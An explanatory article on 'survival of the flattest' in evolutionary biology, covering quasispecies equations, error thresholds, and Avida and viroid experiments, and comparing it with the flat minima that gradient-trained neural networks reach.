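# Survival of the flattest and the preference of gradient training for flat minima

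## What does it mean for a genome or a neural network to be flat?

Survival of the flattest is an effect in evolutionary biology. When copying errors are frequent, a type of organism that reproduces slowly but whose mutated offspring mostly still work can drive out a type that reproduces faster but whose mutated offspring mostly fail. In machine learning, the usual way of training a neural network often ends at a flat minimum, where the network's adjustable numbers can change somewhat without making it perform much worse. Both fields take the word "flat" from the picture of a landscape in which position represents a thing's design and height represents how well or badly it performs. This shared picture does not show that the two effects have a common cause, and asking whether they do requires a definition of flatness in each field.

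### Flat genomes

A genotype is a complete sequence of heritable instructions, such as the RNA of a virus or the code of a digital organism. A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself and competes with other programs for processor time. A mutation is a random change to a genotype, in the simplest case at a single position. A genotype's replication rate is how fast it copies itself, and this rate serves as the measure of fitness for organisms that reproduce asexually.

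A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible genotype. Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932 (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*). His image of peaks and valleys is a simplification, because the space of genotypes is discrete and has far more than two dimensions. Two genotypes are neighbours if they differ at exactly one position. An RNA molecule of 100 letters has 300 neighbours, since each letter can change into any of three others.

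The flatness of a genotype is the share of its one-step mutants that keep most of its fitness. If 60 of those 300 neighbours replicate about as fast as the original, its flatness is 0.2. Biologists use several related measures. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, count only neutral mutants, those whose fitness does not change, and call their share the neutrality of the sequence. Srivastava and colleagues define genotypic robustness as the fraction of neighbours with the same phenotype (observable form or behaviour). "Most of its fitness" is looser than either and needs a cutoff, which determines whether, for example, a mutant that replicates at 95% of the original speed counts.

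A single share also does not show what happens to the remaining mutants. In *Mapping the Peaks*, Franklin, LaBar and Adami (2019) compared mutants carrying up to four changes, from flat and from fast-replicating digital organisms. As expected, the flat genotypes had more neutral mutants and fewer that were damaged but alive. They also had more mutants that could not replicate at all. So a genotype can be flat even if some of its mutations are lethal. Franklin and colleagues concluded that robustness comes from keeping heritable damage low, which fits this result because mutants that cannot replicate pass no damage on.

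Claus Wilke, Chris Adami and three colleagues coined the phrase "survival of the flattest" in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), which reported that slow replicators beat faster ones once mutation was frequent enough. Caltech, where Wilke and Adami worked, presented the phrase as a play on "survival of the fittest". Wilke and Adami credit the effect itself to earlier theoretical work by Schuster and Swetina on landscapes with two peaks of equal or nearly equal height.

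### Flat networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Together, the weights form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The loss measures the network's average error on the training data, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step of SGD draws a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that sample fastest. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Each step is partly random because the mini-batch is drawn at random. While SGD produces a single weight vector, Bayesian learning uses the data to assign a probability to every possible weight vector, and this distribution is called the posterior.

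Low is good in a loss landscape, so the counterpart of a broad peak is a broad valley floor. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term "flat minima" in the 1990s, first in a conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and then in a journal article, *Flat Minima* (1997). They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They measured flatness by the volume of a box around a good weight vector. The box's size depends on how far each weight can move up or down, with all the others moving too, before the error exceeds a fixed tolerance.

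Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cared about the box because it shows how precisely the weights must be specified. In a narrow minimum the weights need many digits, while in a wide one most of them need only a few. A network that takes fewer bits to write down is simpler under the minimum description length principle, which holds that simpler models tend to do better on new data. They built an algorithm to find flat minima by minimising the sum of the training error and the number of bits. The idea that ordinary SGD drifts towards flat minima without such a penalty is a separate one.

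Later work mostly measures flatness by curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue gives the curvature along its direction. At a minimum the slope is zero, so a small move of length r along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λr². The loss therefore rises quickly along directions with large eigenvalues and, to second order, doesn't change along directions with eigenvalue zero. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review measurements of trained networks and report that they consistently have a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero, so the loss is typically almost flat in nearly all directions.

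### How random noise changes the loss

Because there are so many eigenvalues, researchers commonly summarize them with either the largest one or the trace, which is their sum. The trace can be interpreted directly in terms of random damage.

Take a network at a minimum w and add to each weight an independent random amount from a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean zero and variance s². Call the vector of these amounts ε. For small noise, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

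L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + g·ε + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ εᵢ εⱼ

where L is the loss, g its gradient and H the Hessian. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the middle term vanishes. In the last term, the products of noise on two different weights average to zero, because the noise is independent, and the square of the noise on any one weight averages to s². Only the diagonal entries of the Hessian survive:

average rise in loss ≈ ½ s² (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + …) = ½ s² tr(H)

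*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the noise on each weight is proportional to the weight's size. As the variance shrinks, the mean rise in loss divided by the variance approaches half the trace of a Hessian rescaled to match.

How much a change in the weights raises the loss depends on whether the change is random or follows a stiff direction. Suppose a network has a million weights, with ten eigenvalues equal to 100 and all the others equal to 0.001. The trace is about 2,000, and half of it comes from the slack directions because there are so many of them. Noise with s = 0.01 moves the weights by a length of about 10 and raises the loss by about 0.1 on average. Moving the weights by a length of only 0.1 along one of the stiff directions raises the loss by 0.5, which is five times the damage from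 a shift a hundred times shorter. The trace therefore describes tolerance of random change but gives little information about the worst case. If a Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, its largest eigenvalue can lie anywhere between the trace divided by the number of weights and the trace itself, a range that spans a factor of a million in this example.

The formula also holds only for small noise, since a valley that is level at the bottom may have steep walls a short distance out. Cheng and colleagues found that when sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is used to predict performance on new data, the size of the perturbation usually matters much more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue. Curvature also depends on the choice of coordinates, so two networks that compute the same function can have different Hessians.

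### Three claims that are easy to run together

We measure the flatness of a genotype or a neural network by perturbing it and recording how its fitness or loss changes. This measurement does not show how the genotype or network arose.

Here, a process "prefers" flat solutions if, among the solutions within reach, it ends at flat ones more often than their fitness or loss alone would predict. Finding that trained networks are flat does not establish such a preference, because most of the solutions within reach might be flat. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) therefore split the sharpness of a trained network into the minimum that the task and architecture require and the extra that the learning algorithm adds. They then exactly solved a simplified model, a deep network without nonlinearities that learns from noisy labels, whose equally good minima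 include arbitrarily sharp ones. In this model, SGD favours weights at which the gradient varies little from batch to batch, and these are the flattest weights only if the label noise is equally strong in every output dimension. If the noise is uneven, SGD moves to sharper solutions, with no upper limit on their sharpness. The result does not refute the many observations of SGD ending in flat regions, but it implies that flatness is a by-product of SGD's preference for low gradient variation and depends on the data.

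Survival of the flattest is also a strong claim about a process. *Quasispecies Made Simple* describes it as inferior phenotypes displacing superior ones when the inferior phenotype has the larger neutral genotype network (a set of equally fit genotypes linked by single mutations). Inferior here means having a lower individual replication rate.

Whether flat solutions are better is a separate question. For networks, "better" usually means generalising, or performing well on data outside the training set. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, distinguish the "flat minima hypothesis", that flat minima generalise better, from the "volume hypothesis", that gradient descent tends to find minima of large volume. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They then measured the volume of the low-loss region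 around each network, computing the loss on only a small part of the data. The network trained on that small part sat in the largest basin and generalised very poorly. Networks trained on more data sat in much smaller basins of the same landscape and recognised new digits far better. Training on the small part never finds these smaller basins. This fits the volume hypothesis and goes against the idea that the flattest solution is best. Fan and colleagues still hold that, within a given landscape, flat minima generalise better than most sharp ones.

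Flatness does not guarantee generalisation, even when the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped). In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025) constructed such a problem, in which one minimum is perfectly flat, with zero training loss throughout a ball around it, but fails on new data, while a sharp minimum generalises optimally. Flatness does better as a correlate of generalisation, though Cheng and colleagues conclude that sharpness must be combined with at least a measure of the network's complexity, and that some cases remain unexplained even then.

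For genomes, "better" might mean a higher replication rate, and flat genotypes can be worse by that measure. It might also mean a greater capacity to adapt. Srivastava and colleagues define the evolvability of a genotype as the number of different phenotypes that mutation can reach from it. If we count only single mutations, a genotype whose neighbours all share its phenotype is perfectly robust and has zero evolvability. But a phenotype that many linked genotypes produce can border on many other phenotypes, even if each of those genotypes borders on only a few. Whether robustness helps or hinders adaptation can therefore depend on whether we measure evolvability for a single genotype or for the whole linked set.

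### The puzzle

Evolution and gradient training both seem, puzzlingly, to give up some performance for tolerance of change. In the Caltech announcement, Wilke described evolution as trading "replication speed for robustness against mutations". Gradient training appears to make the same trade when it ends in a wide minimum rather than a narrow, slightly deeper one.

A population contains many sequences at once. A genotype's mutants replicate or die, and their fate can count for or against the line that produced them. SGD has only one vector of weights, and its steps follow the slope of the loss, whereas mutations arise without regard to fitness. Because SGD doesn't make perturbed copies of the weights and remove the bad ones, it is not obvious how the quality of neighbouring settings could influence where it settles.

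*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) compares flat minima of the loss with fitness peaks that tolerate neutral drift, the slow accumulation of harmless mutations. It suggests that redundancy explains both, since a network that recognises a pattern by several overlapping features can lose one and still recognise it. The paper offers this as an analogy that fits some observations about network design. The appendix of *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) moves survival of the flattest from discrete sequences into a continuous space like that of network weights, with Gaussian mutations and bell-shaped fitness peaks. The population can still settle on a lower but wider peak over a higher, narrower one, so the effect doesn't depend on discrete sequences. But the calculation still assumes a population that replicates and mutates, which an ordinary training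 run doesn't have.

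## Why can a slower replicator win when mutation is frequent?

A genome's line grows only through offspring that can themselves reproduce, so fast copying helps little if most of the copies are broken. Wilke and Adami illustrate this with two sequences that copy themselves equally fast and make a mutated copy half the time. Every mutation is either harmless or lethal. One mutation in ten is harmless for sequence A, and one in five for sequence B. So 55% of A's offspring are viable (the unmutated half plus a tenth of the rest), compared with 60% of B's. If the offspring inherit these odds, B's descendants multiply about 1.1 times as fast as A's. If nearly every copy carried a mutation, the viable shares would fall to about 10% and 20%, and B's line would grow twice as fast as A's. B would then win even if it copied itself somewhat more slowly than A.

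Real mutants vary in fitness, and mutation can turn one working genotype into another. Quasispecies theory models all of these genotypes together.

### The quasispecies equation

Eigen (1971), in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules*, asked how molecules that copy themselves with errors could have started to evolve at the origin of life. Eigen and Peter Schuster later coined the word "quasispecies" for the stable cloud of related mutants that such copying produces. In the notation of Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, the central equation is

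dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ Aⱼ xⱼ − E xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that has genotype i, and Aⱼ is the replication rate of genotype j. Qᵢⱼ is the probability that a copy of j comes out as i, so Qᵢᵢ is the probability of an exact copy. The sum counts all new copies of i, including miscopies of other genotypes. E is the population's average replication rate, Σⱼ Aⱼ xⱼ. Subtracting E xᵢ keeps the shares adding up to one, as if a steady outflow from a vessel removed the surplus. A genotype spreads only if its production exceeds this average, which rises as better genotypes spread.

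The outflow removes the same fraction of every genotype, so it doesn't change their proportions. Without it, the numbers of each genotype, y, follow the linear equation dy/dt = Wy, where the matrix W has entries Qᵢⱼ Aⱼ, combining replication with mutation. An eigenvector of W is a mixture of genotypes whose proportions stay fixed as it grows, and its eigenvalue λ is its growth rate. We can write a starting population as a sum of these mixtures, each growing as exp(λt). The one with the largest eigenvalue, called the quasispecies, grows fastest and eventually makes up nearly all of the population. With the outflow restored, the shares x stop changing when Wx = Ex, so the population's average replication rate, E, equals the largest eigenvalue.

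Suppose a fast genotype copies itself at rate 2, a slow one copies itself at rate 1, and one copy in ten mutates into the other type. The rows of W are then (1.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9), and its eigenvalues are about 1.82 and 0.88. The eigenvector for the larger eigenvalue is a mixture of 82% fast and 18% slow, with an average rate of 0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 1 = 1.82. The slow genotype never disappears, because the fast one keeps producing it. In the long run, both types grow at 1.82 rather than at their own rates.

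Suppose two fitness peaks are so far apart that mutation practically never leads from one to the other. Each peak has its own cloud with its own largest eigenvalue, and the cloud with the larger eigenvalue wins. This eigenvalue depends on how fast the best genotype replicates and how well its mutants replicate. Schuster and Swetina (1988) analysed this case in *Stationary mutant distributions and evolutionary optimization*. When the two peaks were equally high, the population always ended on the one with the better-replicating neighbours. When that peak was slightly lower than the other, the population settled on the higher peak at low mutation rates and on the lower peak at high rates.

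For genotypes that vary continuously, *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) gives the growth rate on a single smooth peak as K − σ/γ, where K is the height of the peak, γ its width and σ the typical size of a mutation. Without mutation, only the height matters. As σ grows, the growth rate falls faster on a narrow peak than on a wide one, and a population can die out even on a very high peak if it is narrow enough.

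### Two strains and the critical mutation rate

For a numerical example, Wilke and Adami return to mutations that are either neutral or lethal. If a copy carries μ mutations on average, scattered at random, and each is lethal with probability a, then the chance that it carries no lethal mutation is exp(−aμ). A strain's growth rate is its replication speed times this fraction:

growth = speed × exp(−aμ)

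The fast strain has speed 1.1 and a = 0.4, and the robust strain has speed 1.0 and a = 0.2. The robust strain grows faster when

1.0 × exp(−0.2μ) > 1.1 × exp(−0.4μ)

Taking logarithms gives 0.2μ > ln(1.1), so the slower strain wins above a critical mutation rate of 0.48 mutations per genome. At μ = 0.25 the fast strain still leads, with a growth rate of 1.00 against 0.95. At μ = 1 the rates are 0.74 and 0.82, and the slower strain gradually displaces the fast one, even though the fast strain's intact members still copy themselves 10% faster.

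In general, the critical mutation rate is the logarithm of the ratio of speeds divided by the difference in a. Since a lies between 0 and 1, a strain that copies itself ten times as fast can lose only when the rate exceeds ln(10), or about 2.3 mutations per genome, however fragile it is. The effect can still occur when speeds differ greatly. Schuster and Swetina studied peaks of almost equal height, which made the effect seem limited to strains with similar speeds, but Wilke (2001), in *Selection for Fitness vs. Selection for Robustness in RNA Secondary Structure Folding*, showed that the heights can differ dramatically if the difference in robustness is equally dramatic.

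Wilke tested the formula on simulated RNA molecules 62 letters long. Molecules that folded into one shape replicated at rate 1, those that folded into another at rate 1.1, and all others practically not at all. As the equations predicted, in populations of 1,000 the advantage switched from the faster fold to the more robust one at an error rate of about 2% per letter, or 1.24 errors per copy. By the formula, a switch at that point requires the two folds to differ in *a* by only about 0.08. Near that error rate, the two folds grew at nearly the same rate, so the losing one took very long to disappear.

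The formula also shows why population geneticists could overlook the effect. In 1966 Motoo Kimura and Takeo Maruyama calculated that the average fitness of an asexual population is exp(−μ) times that of its fastest member, regardless of the fitness landscape. As Wilke and Adami point out, the calculation assumed that the fastest sequence has no neutral mutations, which corresponds to a = 1 for every strain. Mutation then reduces every strain's growth by the same proportion, so the fastest strain wins.

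### The error threshold

Eigen's original question concerned a single peak: how inaccurate can copying become before a population loses its best sequence? Take a master sequence of L letters that replicates at rate A, while every other sequence replicates at a lower rate B. If each letter comes out right with probability q, the master produces exact copies of itself at rate A qᴸ. The other sequences produce copies at rate B, and almost none of these happen to restore the master, so we can neglect them. If the master persists, its share x settles where its growth matches the population average:

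A qᴸ = A x + B (1 − x), so x = (A qᴸ − B) / (A − B)

The share reaches zero when A qᴸ = B. This is the error threshold, at q = (B/A)^(1/L).

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011) uses a master sequence with replication rate A = 10, competitors with rate B = 2, and a sequence length of L = 20 letters. The threshold is then a copying accuracy of q = 0.923 per letter, or an error rate of 7.7%. The master makes up 77% of the population at a 1% error rate, but only 20% at 5%. Above 7.7% it disappears, although it still replicates five times as fast as any competitor.

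Eigen treated the threshold as a limit on how much information a genome can hold. The longest sequence that selection can maintain has about ln(A/B)/(1 − q) letters. With a fivefold advantage and a 1% error rate, this is about 160 letters. A fiftyfold advantage raises the limit only to about 390, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the advantage. Cutting the error rate to a tenth raises the limit tenfold.

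The error threshold and the critical mutation rate are easy to confuse. Above the error threshold, the population leaves the peak and, if all other sequences are equally fit, spreads over the whole space of sequences. Above the critical mutation rate, it moves to a lower, flatter peak. Lethal mutations also affect the two differently. If every mutant of the master is dead, then B = 0 and the threshold falls to q = 0, so in an infinite population of constant total size no realistic error rate removes the master. Wilke cites a proof by Günter Wagner and Peter Krall that an error threshold exists only if a landscape has no lethal genotypes. But in a model by Tejero and colleagues, where only some positions are lethal, the threshold still exists, at a higher error rate. A critical mutation rate can exist without living mutants of lower fitness, as in the two-strain example, where every harmful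 mutation is lethal.

A population goes extinct when it produces too few viable offspring to replace its losses, and neither threshold marks that point. *Quasispecies Made Simple* therefore argues that drugs that kill viruses by raising their mutation rate push them over an extinction threshold rather than an error threshold.

One example from Tejero and colleagues contains both thresholds. Cloud A has a master with speed 10 and mutants with speed 6. Cloud B has a slower but more robust master with speed 8 and mutants with speed 5. In both clouds, further mutation does not harm the mutants. Cloud A wins at error rates below 2.8% per letter, and cloud B wins between 2.8% and 4.1%. Above 4.1% cloud A wins again, even though it has lost its master, which it cannot maintain above its error threshold of 3.4%. Its mutants replicate at speed 6 whatever the error rate, and by then cloud B's master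 produces intact copies more slowly than that.

### Small populations

The equations describe an infinite population. In a finite population, chance also affects which individuals reproduce. This effect, called genetic drift, can eliminate the fastest genotype from a small population. Wilke found that the equations predicted the RNA simulations well for populations of several hundred or more, but less well for very small ones. Iñaki Comas and colleagues later found, using digital organisms, that population size had little effect on the critical mutation rate, even in populations as small as 250.

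Aston, Channon and colleagues (2013) studied smaller populations in *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*. Their landscape had a narrow peak of height 15 and a broad one of height 10, and half of each population started on each. They ran every combination of population size and mutation rate 2,000 times, for 10,000 generations each. They defined the critical mutation rate as the rate at which 95% of runs had lost the narrow peak, and the error threshold as the rate at which 95% had lost the broad one. For 100 individuals with genomes of 30 letters, the critical mutation rate was 1.08% per letter and the error threshold was 1.85%. Both rates fell steeply in smaller populations and levelled off in larger ones, which explains why the earlier studies saw little effect of population size.

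A small population therefore loses its fast genotypes at mutation rates that a large one would withstand. Flat genotypes may not do well in a small population either. At the critical rate of 1.08%, 52% of the runs also lost the broad peak. Aston and colleagues count peaks lost by chance together with peaks lost in competition, and their individuals exchange stretches of genome when they reproduce, which the quasispecies equation does not include. For these reasons, the direction of the shift is more informative than the exact percentages.

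### How a single robust mutant takes over

So far both strains have been present in large numbers from the start. In nature, a robust strain would begin as a single mutant in a population of faster replicators. It would have to survive its first few generations before it had enough descendants for its robustness to make a difference.

Wilke (2003), in *Probability of fixation of an advantageous mutant in a viral quasispecies*, calculated the chance of fixation, which here means that the mutant becomes the ancestor of the whole population. The method treats its descendants as a branching process, a family tree in which each individual has a random number of offspring. Let Mᵢⱼ be the average number of offspring of genotype j that a parent of genotype i leaves in one generation, while the established population holds its size constant. A family dies out only if the families of all its offspring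 die out. If the numbers of offspring follow a Poisson distribution, the fixation probability πᵢ of a mutant with genotype i satisfies

1 − πᵢ = exp(−Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ πⱼ)

For a linked set of genotypes, this equation has a solution with positive probabilities only if the largest eigenvalue of M exceeds one. That eigenvalue measures how fast the mutant's eventual cloud of descendants would grow relative to the established cloud, so the mutant's own replication rate doesn't determine whether it can take over.

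The two strains from before show how this is possible. Suppose the fast strain is established at one mutation per genome, and the growth rates are offspring per generation. A third of the fast population is dead mutants, which lower its average replication rate from 1.1 to 0.74. A robust newcomer with a rate of 1.0 is slower than the fast strain's intact members but well above this average. Counting its viable mutants, it leaves 1.11 working offspring per generation. Only 0.50 of these are exact copies, so its own sequence would soon disappear even if its descendants survived. By the equation, its chance of taking over is 19%. Otherwise it dies out by bad luck, as most advantageous mutants do.

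This calculation gives every robust descendant the same chance of fixation. On a real landscape the chances differ, and Wilke measured by how much for a set of 51,028 RNA sequences, each 18 letters long, that fold into the same shape. At a mutation probability of 0.5 per copy, sequences with equal replication rates and equally many neutral neighbours had fixation probabilities that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. A mutant's chance of fixation therefore depends on more than its immediate neighbours. A sequence with few neutral neighbours can still do well if those neighbours lead to a region where neutral mutations are common.

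### Is the flattest simply the fittest?

Tejero and colleagues argue that "survival of the flattest" is consistent with natural selection, though the phrase sounds like an exception to it. They define effective fitness as replication speed times robustness, the fraction of offspring that keep the parent's phenotype. By this definition, selection favours the fittest at every mutation rate. The fittest replicator is usually the fastest when mutation is rare, but it may be the flattest when mutation is frequent. Tejero and colleagues would keep the phrase but contrast "selection for replicative speed" with "selection for mutational robustness".

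Tejero and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the error threshold. At the threshold, A qᴸ = B, so the master and the mass of mutants have equal effective fitness. Above it, the mutants outcompete the master because they replicate at rate B and further mutation does not lower that rate. Tejero and colleagues therefore regard the loss of the master as survival of the flattest within one cloud, although they reserve the phrase itself for competition between separate clouds. Some biologists instead describe the threshold as the point where mutation overpowers selection.

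The mathematics supports the view that this is ordinary selection, since the strain with the largest eigenvalue wins in every case. Some of the disagreement is only about the word "fitness". If it means an individual's replication rate, then selection can lower the fitness of the surviving strain, which is the surprise that "survival of the flattest" expresses. If it means the long-run growth of a line of descent, the result is not surprising. The second definition risks circularity, because whatever survives would count as the fittest. The theory avoids this because we can measure speed and robustness separately, before any competition, and predict the mutation rate at which the winner should change.

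### Does selection act on groups?

A second dispute is over what selection acts on. In Wilke's 2001 paper, it acts on "the whole group of mutants, rather than on individuals", because robustness enters the equations as an average over the cloud of mutants. A robust sequence in a fragile cloud can lose to a less robust sequence in a robust cloud. Lauring and Andino (2010) go further in *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses*, writing that "the unit of selection is the population as a whole" and describing the mutants as cooperating. Domingo, Martínez-González and colleagues, in *A general and biomedical perspective of viral quasispecies*, also list cooperation among the reasons a viral quasispecies behaves as a unit of selection.

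Cooperation between mutants does occur. Lauring and Andino describe an experiment in which poliovirus taken from the brains of mice could reach the brain again when injected with a genetically diverse population, but not with a uniform one. But the quasispecies equation does not include cooperation, because each genotype's replication rate is fixed regardless of the rest of the population. Wilke notes that the eigenvalue solution no longer holds if fitness depends on how common the other mutants are, as it would if they helped one another.

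Survival of the flattest doesn't require a group in the usual sense, because the members of a cloud are linked only by producing one another through mutation. The branching process starts from one individual and counts its descendants, so selection can naturally be described as acting on lineages. A lineage's success takes several generations to show, because a genotype's prospects depend on its mutants and on their mutants in turn. The "group" in Wilke's earlier wording is this lineage, and that paper notes that the usual conditions for group selection, such as separate subpopulations or altruism, are absent.

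Wilke's later paper also argues that quasispecies theory does not compete with population genetics. Without mutation, the quasispecies equation for two genotypes becomes the standard equation for the spread of a beneficial gene. With mutation, it gives the standard balance in which selection removes harmful variants as fast as mutation creates them. Kimura and Maruyama's model is another special case. Wilke and Adami call the theory an extension of standard population genetics to high mutation rates and very large numbers of possible sequences. In this view, survival of the flattest needs no new evolutionary force, and any model of an asexual population that correctly tracks mutants and their offspring at high mutation rates should produce it.

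## What did the experiments with digital organisms, viroids and viruses find?

Testing the theory requires a fast-replicating competitor, a slower one that is more robust to mutation, and a way to change the mutation rate without changing anything else. The faster competitor should win when mutations are rare, and the slower one when they are frequent. Researchers have run versions of this test on self-copying computer programs, viroids (tiny infectious RNA molecules) and an RNA virus. The programs give the cleanest results because experimenters can set their mutation rate directly. Raising a virus's mutation rate requires a chemical or radiation, which may also harm the virus or its host in other ways.

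### The Avida experiment

Avida is a software platform for evolution experiments. As *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes it, each organism has a circular genome of simple computer instructions, which a virtual processor executes. Each organism occupies one cell of a grid whose opposite edges join. To reproduce, an organism must copy its genome, and its offspring replaces another organism. Organisms that need less processor time to copy themselves tend to spread.

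Copying errors may replace one instruction with another or duplicate a stretch of the program. The experimenter sets the chance of an error per instruction. At 0.5%, a genome of 100 instructions acquires half a mutation per copy on average. A program's fitness depends on how fast it replicates when it runs, so nobody specifies the fitness landscape in advance, whereas theorists do when they postulate one narrow peak and one broad peak.

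In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Adami and colleagues evolved two populations from each of 40 different ancestors for 1,000 generations. The two populations in each pair had identical environments but different mutation rates, 0.5 mutations per genome in one and 2 in the other. About 61% of copies carry no mutation at the lower rate, compared with about 14% at the higher rate.

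The team then compared the most common genotype from each population with its counterpart. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the genotype from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as the other. The two genotypes in each of these 12 pairs competed in populations of 3,600 at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the fast genotype won at low rates, but the slow one won above a critical mutation rate, which varied from 0.88 to about 3.6 mutations per genome.

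Wilke and colleagues chose the 12 pairs for their large difference in speed, which made the test harder for the slow genotypes and their wins more striking. But because the pairs were not a random sample, we can't infer from 12 wins out of 12 how often a high mutation rate produces slow, robust organisms. The competitions left out the other 28 pairs, in which the low-mutation genotype had a smaller lead or none. The choice also affects the critical rates, because a slow genotype needs more mutation to overcome a larger speed disadvantage.

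### Random starting conditions

In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005) repeated the competitions with the same 12 pairs. They started each competition with equal numbers of both types, ran it for 50 generations and tested six mutation rates from 0.5 to 3 per genome. They took the critical rate to be the midpoint between the highest rate at which the fast type won and the lowest at which the slow type won.

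The main change Comas and colleagues made was to the organisms' starting fitness values. When a competition starts, Avida has not yet measured how fast any organism replicates, so it gives each one an arbitrary provisional fitness. These values stagger the organisms' access to the processor and keep them from all trying to replicate at once. Wilke and colleagues had drawn one random set of values for each pair and reused it in every competition. When Comas and colleagues did the same, they got nearly the same critical mutation rates as the original study. Drawing new values for every run raised the average critical rate in populations of 3,600 from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per genome.

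The pairs differed considerably, which the averages don't show. The critical rate rose in eight pairs, stayed the same in two and fell in one, from above 3 to 0.5. The twelfth pair showed no clear pattern, so the original result of a clean switch in every pair did not fully hold after the change. Several values are at 0.5 or 3, the ends of the tested range, so the true switch in those pairs may lie outside it. The individual rates are rough because each setting had only six runs.

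Varying the starting values also showed that population size had some influence. In one pair the critical rate rose from 0.5 in a population of 250 to 1.75 in populations of 3,600 or more, and in another it rose from 0.5 to 2.75. But in other pairs it stayed constant or nearly constant, and in one it fell slightly. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Comas and colleagues found a significant correlation in only one pair. Aston and colleagues later found in their simulations that the critical rate rose with population size. In the experiments by Comas and colleagues, genome length, which ranged from 54 to 272 instructions, had no clear effect.

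Comas and colleagues argued that real viruses could not mutate often enough for the flattest to win. They listed estimates of about 0.8 to 1.1 mutations per genome for poliovirus, influenza A and vesicular stomatitis virus, and of 0.03 to 0.43 for four retroviruses, including HIV, and they treated a rate of about one as the viruses' error threshold. Most of the critical rates in Avida were higher. They wrote that the "vast majority" exceeded 2, although in populations of 3,600 only six of the 11 measurable pairs did.

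This argument has two weak points. A virus's usual mutation rate differs from its error threshold, which depends on how much faster the best sequence replicates than its mutants. Also, a critical rate measured on pairs with a large difference in speed doesn't apply to pairs with a small difference. In the two-strain formula, a pair with a speed ratio of 1.5 that switches at 2 mutations per genome must differ by about 0.2 in the share of mutations that are lethal. If the speed advantage were only 5% and the difference in robustness stayed the same, the switch would come at about 0.24 mutations per genome, which is within the range of the virus estimates. The Avida rates show that mutation can overcome a large speed disadvantage, but they don't establish a minimum rate for the effect.

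### What makes a digital genotype flat?

The competitions show which genotype wins, but not what its mutants are like. Franklin and colleagues repeated the original experiment to examine the mutants, and found an unexpected surplus of dead ones around flat genotypes.

The extra dead mutants are hard to explain with the quasispecies equation. A damaged mutant that still reproduces adds a little to the growth of its mutant cloud, and a dead one adds nothing, so making a harmful mutation lethal can never raise the cloud's growth rate. It can still help in a finite population, where a slightly damaged lineage may take over by chance and leave the whole population less fit, which a dead mutant cannot do. The lethal mutations may also be a side effect of changes that made other mutations harmless. Franklin and colleagues favour a direct role for lethality, and conclude that more neutrality and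 more lethality can both make a population robust.

They also measured epistasis, the extent to which the effect of one mutation depends on others. If two mutations each halve the replication rate and act independently, a genotype with both should replicate at a quarter of the original rate. Epistasis is positive if the double mutant replicates faster than this and negative if it replicates more slowly. On average, the flat genotypes showed no epistasis and the fast ones showed positive epistasis, so the first mutation in a fast genotype did a larger share of the harm. The flat populations became robust without strong negative epistasis, which some theorists had expected robust populations to rely on because it makes heavily mutated lineages die out quickly.

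Even in simulations, a high mutation rate doesn't always favour the flatter cloud. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* studied simulated RNA molecules that interact when they replicate. Some clouds were steep, with one persistent master sequence, while others were flat, with many different sequences and no master. Their overall replication rates were similar. The steep clouds quickly beat the flat ones in every pairing but one, where the steep cloud was close to its error threshold. Parasites, which benefit from other molecules' copying, were much more common in the flat clouds. The quasispecies equation leaves out such interactions between molecules.

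### The viroid experiment

A viroid is a small RNA molecule that infects plants and encodes no proteins. Its function depends largely on how it folds, so a mutation that leaves the fold unchanged is probably harmless. *The Fittest versus the Flattest* (Codoñer, Daròs and colleagues, *PLoS Pathogens*, 2006) compared two viroid species. One multiplied quickly and varied little, while the other multiplied slowly and varied a lot. A larger share of the slower species' possible single mutations left its predicted fold intact.

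The researchers infected the same plants with both viroid species, and under normal conditions the fast one outcompeted the slow one. When they exposed infected plants to short-wave ultraviolet light, which causes mutations in viroids, the slow viroid could outcompete the fast one, according to the abstract.

Later descriptions differ in how strongly they state this result. The review *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* reports that ultraviolet light made competition favour the robust viroid. Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, write more cautiously that the slow viroid improved its fitness relative to the fast one, which is "compatible with" survival of the flattest. A slow viroid can improve its relative fitness without overtaking the fast one.

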